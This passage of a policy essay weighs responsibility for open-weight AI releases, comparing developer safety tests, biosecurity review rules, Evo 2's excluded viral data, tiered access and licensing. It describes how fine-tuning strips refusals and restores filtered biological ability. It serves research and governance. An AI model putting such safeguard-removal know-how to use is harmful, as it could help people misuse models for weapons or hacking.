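| Who ran the tests | OpenAI, with outside reviewers | British and American governments | Thinking Machines and four outside organisations |
| Dangerous subjects | Biology and hacking | Hacking | Weapons and hacking, among others |
| Fine-tuning for the worst case | Yes | None reported | Yes |
| Published result that would have stopped release | No | No | No |

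A developer that claims to have taken due care should at least test what a modifier could turn its model into. For a model with advanced scientific or hacking ability, that means removing the refusals and training it in the dangerous subject, with realistic tools and a stated budget. The budget should reflect what companies could spend, as well as what criminals could. METR notes that OpenAI's test did not account for a biology start-up that could retrain the model for good reasons and publish a more dangerous version.

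The developer should test rival open-weight models in the same way, and closed models in the form available to the public. Test scores are an uncertain guide to real ability, so the most capable models also need trials in which novices attempt safe versions of dangerous tasks, some with the model and some with only a search engine. The developer should write down in advance which result would stop the release, and show it to someone independent. It should also check for accidental harm from training on ordinary data, since none of these three assessments reports such a check.

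Not every lab can afford all of this. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on high-end chips, or about $6.3 million at an assumed $3 an hour, so spending $1 million on a simulated attack would add about a sixth to the cost. A university releasing a small chat model should not have to simulate an attack. It could show that its model is weaker than an open-weight model that has already been tested thoroughly, and run only the cheap checks for accidental harm. That is probably all the lab in the boiler case needed to do.

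### What evidence from real incidents would settle

Pre-release tests can only predict harm, and little actual harm has been documented. In 2024, NTIA could say only that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain other people's login details. The clearest evidence is that offenders have adapted open image models to create child abuse images depicting particular children, which a search engine cannot do and a well-guarded closed service would refuse to do.

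For other harms, investigators would need to find out which model the offender used, who had modified it, and what it contributed. Seized computers may hold the model file and the conversations, and companies that rent out models may have records. Investigators could then try the same requests on older open-weight models and public closed ones. If offenders kept succeeding at steps that only the newest open-weight models helped with, developers would have to accept a larger share of responsibility. The case for blaming developers for each new release would be much weaker if most offenders had used older models or bypassed the safeguards on closed ones.

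A lack of incidents is weaker evidence of safety from rare disasters than from common harms. If three years pass without an attack of a given kind, the usual statistical rule for events that have not yet happened still allows a true rate as high as one a year. Harm from bad repair advice should show up much sooner. Safety agencies that already investigate carbon monoxide poisonings could ask whether anyone had consulted an AI system, and record both the assistant and its underlying model.

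## Where the life-science comparison holds and where it fails

None of the organisations that tested gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and Inkling published a result that would have stopped a release. American biologists who take federal money work under stricter rules that have someone other than the researcher decide whether a dangerous project goes ahead. Several writers want something similar for AI models. Whether it would work depends on how closely publishing weights resembles publishing a dangerous experiment.

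### What each field releases

| | Dual-use life-science research | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| What comes out | Findings, methods and data | A working tool |
| Who reviews it | The scientist, a committee at the institution and the funder | Usually only the developer |
| Who pays | Largely public funders | Mostly private companies |
| Physical bottlenecks | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill | The same for biology, but almost none for hacking |
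| Can anyone undo the release? | No | No |
| How people recognise the hazard | Largely from the planned experiment | Largely from tests after training |
| Sanction for a breach | Loss of funding, or prison under the select-agent rules | Fines for some developers, as under the EU's AI Act |

Life-science research and open-weight AI are most alike in that nobody can take back a published finding or a downloaded model. This is the best reason to review either one before release.

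The comparison is stronger for dangers that require difficult laboratory work. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that someone with a computer-generated DNA sequence still has to turn it into physical material, assemble it correctly and test it in a laboratory. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* adds that making large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive. These steps hold up a person with a model much as they hold up a person with a journal article. The comparison is weaker for hacking, because a hacker can run a model's code at once, and for the deliberate version of the boiler case, because the landlord needs little more than a screwdriver.

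### Extending the biology rules to language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, argue that powerful language models should count as dual-use research of concern. They argue that nothing in the biologists' definition of that category confines it to biology. They accept the tool-maker argument for something like a kitchen knife, so they don't consider the possibility of misuse enough on its own. They suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use.

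They then match each of the seven effects that the American biosecurity advisory board used to identify worrying experiments with a digital counterpart. Making a disease agent more harmful corresponds to producing more persuasive disinformation or stronger cyberattacks. Defeating a vaccine corresponds to outpacing the tools that detect machine-written text. Widening the range of species a disease can infect corresponds to making attacks cheap enough for more people to attempt.

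The H5N1 strains at the centre of the 2011 dispute did not exist in nature, which is how Grinbaum and Adomaitis answer the objection that germs are natural while people build AI systems. The answer is good, but their list has a more serious problem. The original categories cover only a few experiments, while the digital ones cover almost any capable chatbot. The lab's chat model would need a review because it can write persuasive text cheaply, though reviewers would find nothing in it comparable to a pandemic. The comparison works better for models that could help with the dangerous experiments themselves, or with something similarly destructive.

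Reviewers would also find the benefits hard to weigh. A flu researcher can say what an experiment is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge. They also concede that the biology rules would lack "teeth" because they work mainly through public funding, which the major language-model developers do not need. They still see political value in the label but do not want it to mean a ban. Their practical requests are fairly modest. Developers would run standard tests for deliberate abuse, have independent people look for unintended harm, and publish the results with the model.

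Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose sharing responsibility along the whole supply chain. They compare developers to parents, who are not responsible for everything their children go on to do. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the World Health Organization similarly divides responsibility in biology among scientists, institutions, funders, publishers, governments and companies.

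### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against borrowing another field's rules without checking that they fit. They ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent the misuse. Attackers gain little if they could have discovered the knowledge themselves or lack the skill to apply it. Defenders gain a lot only when a remedy exists and they can spread it easily.

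Publishing software flaws often helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and distribute it through automatic updates. Publication helps defenders less in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Some viruses have no vaccine. Learning how to design a uranium centrifuge brings someone closer to making a bomb but doesn't help them build a shelter.

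Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to resemble software less than many AI researchers assume, because its misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can update. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. People rely on voices to recognise one another, and a system to detect fakes might have to monitor everybody's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make people less secure in a significant share of cases.

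Supporters of open release reply that defenders need capable models too, but how much they benefit from publication depends on who they are. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies could probably make the relevant discoveries themselves, so publication helps them less. A hospital or a small firm could not, so it has more to gain.

Their favourable view of software also looks dated, because a fix protects people only if it reaches them before an attack does, and GLM-5.3 quickly turned Firefox fixes into attacks.

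The same framework helps explain why releasing a tool differs from releasing a finding. Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a discovery. Ten could make the discovery themselves, 90 could follow a published paper, and 900 could do neither. Publishing the paper adds 90 potential attackers, while releasing a tool that those 90 and half of the other 900 can operate adds 540. Shevlane and Dafoe note that weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

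They reject the excuse that another team would soon have published the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" But their analysis leaves out the wider benefits of openness, so a release that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worthwhile.

Most of this concerns deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends it to accidents. When the danger comes from a defect in the technology, the researcher can delay publication to fix the defect. In the accidental version of the boiler case, the lab could delay release until the model's caution was less fragile.

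### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Biological AI models belong to both AI and the life sciences. They learn from DNA, proteins and other biological data much as language models learn from text, and researchers use them to study diseases and design medicines. The Arc Institute and its partners trained one such model, Evo 2, on trillions of DNA building blocks and made its weights public.

The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells. As they had hoped, the finished model did poorly on tasks involving those viruses. They had to decide for themselves what to leave out. The biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is risky, so some developers make their "best guess".

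Data left out of a model's training can still be on the internet, where others can find it and use it to fine-tune the model. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had excluded, which restored some of the missing ability. It is hard to say how much because, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out, nobody had trained a matching version of Evo 2 on the full data. That later study trained protein models with different levels of filtering to allow a proper comparison.

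No law made anyone responsible for this check. Evo 2's developers tested their own model, and six researchers chose to run the fine-tuning study. Two of the six, including Pannu, also co-wrote the paper that introduced Evo 2. That connection probably helped the group design a good test, but a formal system would ideally use a reviewer with no connection to the model.

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,100 biological models which found that fewer than 1.5 per cent had any safeguard against misuse. Developers who do add safeguards generally have no outside party to confirm that they work.

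Excluding the viruses from the training data was still an easy and sensible precaution, and developers who take it are less at fault than those who never consider it. It may protect biological models less well than language models, because much of the viral data is already in public databases, while an attacker might have to spend heavily to replace the text missing from a language model's training data.

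A person who puts the data back may also have a good reason, such as vaccine research. But the resulting model could be more dangerous than the one the original developers released, so that person should review it again before sharing it, as biologists must when they build on a published experiment.

### Reviewing a model before anyone trains it

Hanke and colleagues want the first review to take place before training if the model is reasonably expected to have a dangerous ability or if there is a plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Reviewers would score the risks and benefits, combine the scores and recommend proportionate precautions, such as leaving out some of the data, limiting access or, as a last resort, not building the model. A plan to publish the weights would raise the risk score.

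Early review matters because developers can leave data out only before they train on it. The proposal assumes that they know what they are trying to build. This is often true of biological models, which tend to have a specific purpose, but much less true of general-purpose models, whose dangerous abilities can emerge without anyone intending them. Hanke and colleagues consider early review less suitable for general-purpose models. *CRISPR Treatments for AI-Designed Synthetic Viruses* similarly argues that existing oversight works best when a project has a defined organism, methods and materials. A company training a general-purpose model would need its main review after training, when tests could show what the model can do.

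Reviewers also need a way to recognise danger. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking at what a model enables people to do, instead of checking its outputs against a list of pathogens. Lists are easy to follow but miss new dangers, which is partly why the horsepox project escaped American review.

In *Catching bugs*, a study of the select-agent rules, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) see some value in lists because they give inspectors clear instructions, but they prefer Canada's combination of a list with a risk assessment for anything potentially dangerous that is not on the list. An AI regulator could similarly require certain tests of every advanced model and ask the developer to investigate whatever those tests might miss.

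Early review might lead researchers to stay silent about a risk if they expected to lose time or funding, and slow reviews could drive projects to countries with weaker oversight. *Virologist Opinions* warns that badly designed rules could lose the benefits of AI without reducing the danger much. Hanke and colleagues would start with voluntary reviews and, if trials show that the process works, make them compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

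*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data as well. It sorts biological data into five levels, and the lowest covers the vast majority and has no restrictions. At the two highest levels, approved researchers would run their programs inside a secure system and take out only results that had passed a check. If modifiers could not easily get the data they needed to make a model dangerous, developers could publish weights with less worry.

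The scheme covers only new data, so it would not remove what is already online. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it would also need revision if models learned more than expected from less sensitive data. They would lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak, which partly answers Ron Fouchier's complaint in the H5N1 dispute that countries fighting a disease need the full details.

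### Tiers between open and closed

Tiered release applies the same idea to the models themselves. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would keep most models open but let only vetted researchers download the most capable ones. It bases this restriction on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to trusted users who meet security standards. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a closed environment without receiving its weights. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose tiers for biological tools, partly because controlled access makes it possible to oversee their use.

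Toh and Jain would have regulators, not developers, decide who gets access. A regulator would assign a system to tier 1, 2 or 3 on each of four measures and apply the highest result:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, subject area, use and safety)

Anyone could download tier 1 models. Some tier 2 models would require registration and identity checks, and developers would not publish the weights of tier 3 models.

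The lab's chat model would probably score 1 for capability, autonomy and subject area. Its safety result is harder to predict. Under Toh and Jain's rules, a model with removable safeguards gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. No refusal safeguard has yet reliably survived fine-tuning, so a strict regulator could move nearly every open tier 1 model up. The regulator could avoid that only by disregarding removable refusals in models that could do little serious harm without them.

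Vetting also fails if a single approved researcher leaks the weights. Toh and Jain accept that leaks will happen, that developers in some countries will publish regardless, and that restrictions concentrate power in fewer hands. They expect tiers to make the spread of dangerous models rarer and more expensive, not to stop it.

Approval can also be slow. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and that researchers have little chance to appeal. Researchers outside well-known institutions could find it especially hard to qualify, although they are among those whom open weights help most.

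### Who could replace the funder

These proposals need someone who can make developers comply. In American biology, that is mostly the funder. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) suggests that funders of university AI research use the same power by requiring, as a grant condition, that a committee review work on autonomous systems before anyone publishes or licenses it. Grant conditions could also cover many biological models, because most of their developers work at universities and other research institutions. A company that pays for its own training can ignore these conditions.

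This is the biggest difference between the two fields, but it applies to only part of the biological system, since the select-agent rules bind private companies too. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that by 2016 the government had suspended or revoked about ten registrations in a programme with roughly 300 registered organisations. They think the programme is a good precedent for licensing high-risk AI development, partly because it covers research as well as finished products.

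Bloomfield and colleagues consider it a weakness even in biology that many rules apply only to researchers with government grants. AI regulators would therefore do better to copy biology's licensing requirements than its grant conditions.

Licensing AI would still be harder than licensing pathogens, because inspectors would have to run tests to find a dangerous ability in a model. Anderson-Samways and Acharya judge that most select-agent inspectors have adequate expertise but note that governments have struggled to hire AI specialists.

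A national licence also does not bind developers abroad. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high weapons-related risk. Meanwhile, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of a model that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the same risk, but the example shows how little one developer's caution can achieve if another publishes a similar model.

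| Who has leverage | Whom they could reach | Whom they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public funders | Universities and other grant holders | Companies that pay for their own work |
| A national licensing authority | Developers in that country | Developers abroad |
| Regulators who control access to a market | Foreign companies that do business there | Developers with no business there |
| Insurers and investors | Companies that need insurance or capital | Hobbyists and companies that can do without |
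| Hosts and cloud providers | Modifiers who share models or rent computers | People who run small models at home |

Control over market access is probably the closest substitute for control over grants, because a company that wants customers has something to lose. The EU already uses it to impose duties on foreign developers. But Pannu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act excludes models used exclusively for scientific research, so it could miss some biological models. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* also proposes that insurers, investors and grant-makers consider biosafety standards before they commit money. That could help with start-ups but would do little about hobbyists.

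### Which duties could carry over

The duty to name a responsible person would transfer easily to AI. In biology that person is the lead scientist. An AI company could name an executive to certify how it tested fine-tuned versions of a model and what it found. A statute would have to set the penalty for a false statement because, unlike in biology, there is no grant to withdraw.

Institutional review would need more changes. A company's committee would be judging a product that its employer's income might depend on, and Hanke and colleagues worry that commercial interests would influence the outcome. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body to enforce their rules, even against universities, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They also suggest regional committees, which a small AI lab could use instead of setting up its own. The lab would need a committee only if its model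 reached a set level of ability.

Supplier checks are especially valuable in biology because they do not depend on the model's developer. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* identifies two critical choke points, DNA synthesis and safeguards in the models. A company that screens its DNA orders can stop a dangerous one whether the customer used a Chinese model, an American model or a journal article. Screening can work even if a model's weights have been public for years.

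Companies that run biological models for customers could verify their customers' identities. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a three-tier system for this, inspired by anti-money-laundering rules. They argue that filters work badly in biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new design will do. Identity checks avoid some of that difficulty, but only while the weights stay private.

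Hacking has no equivalent of the DNA supplier. A cloud company can ask why a customer is renting so many chips, but someone who already has a capable model and a suitable computer may not need to buy anything else. Reviewing models before release therefore matters more for hacking than for biology.
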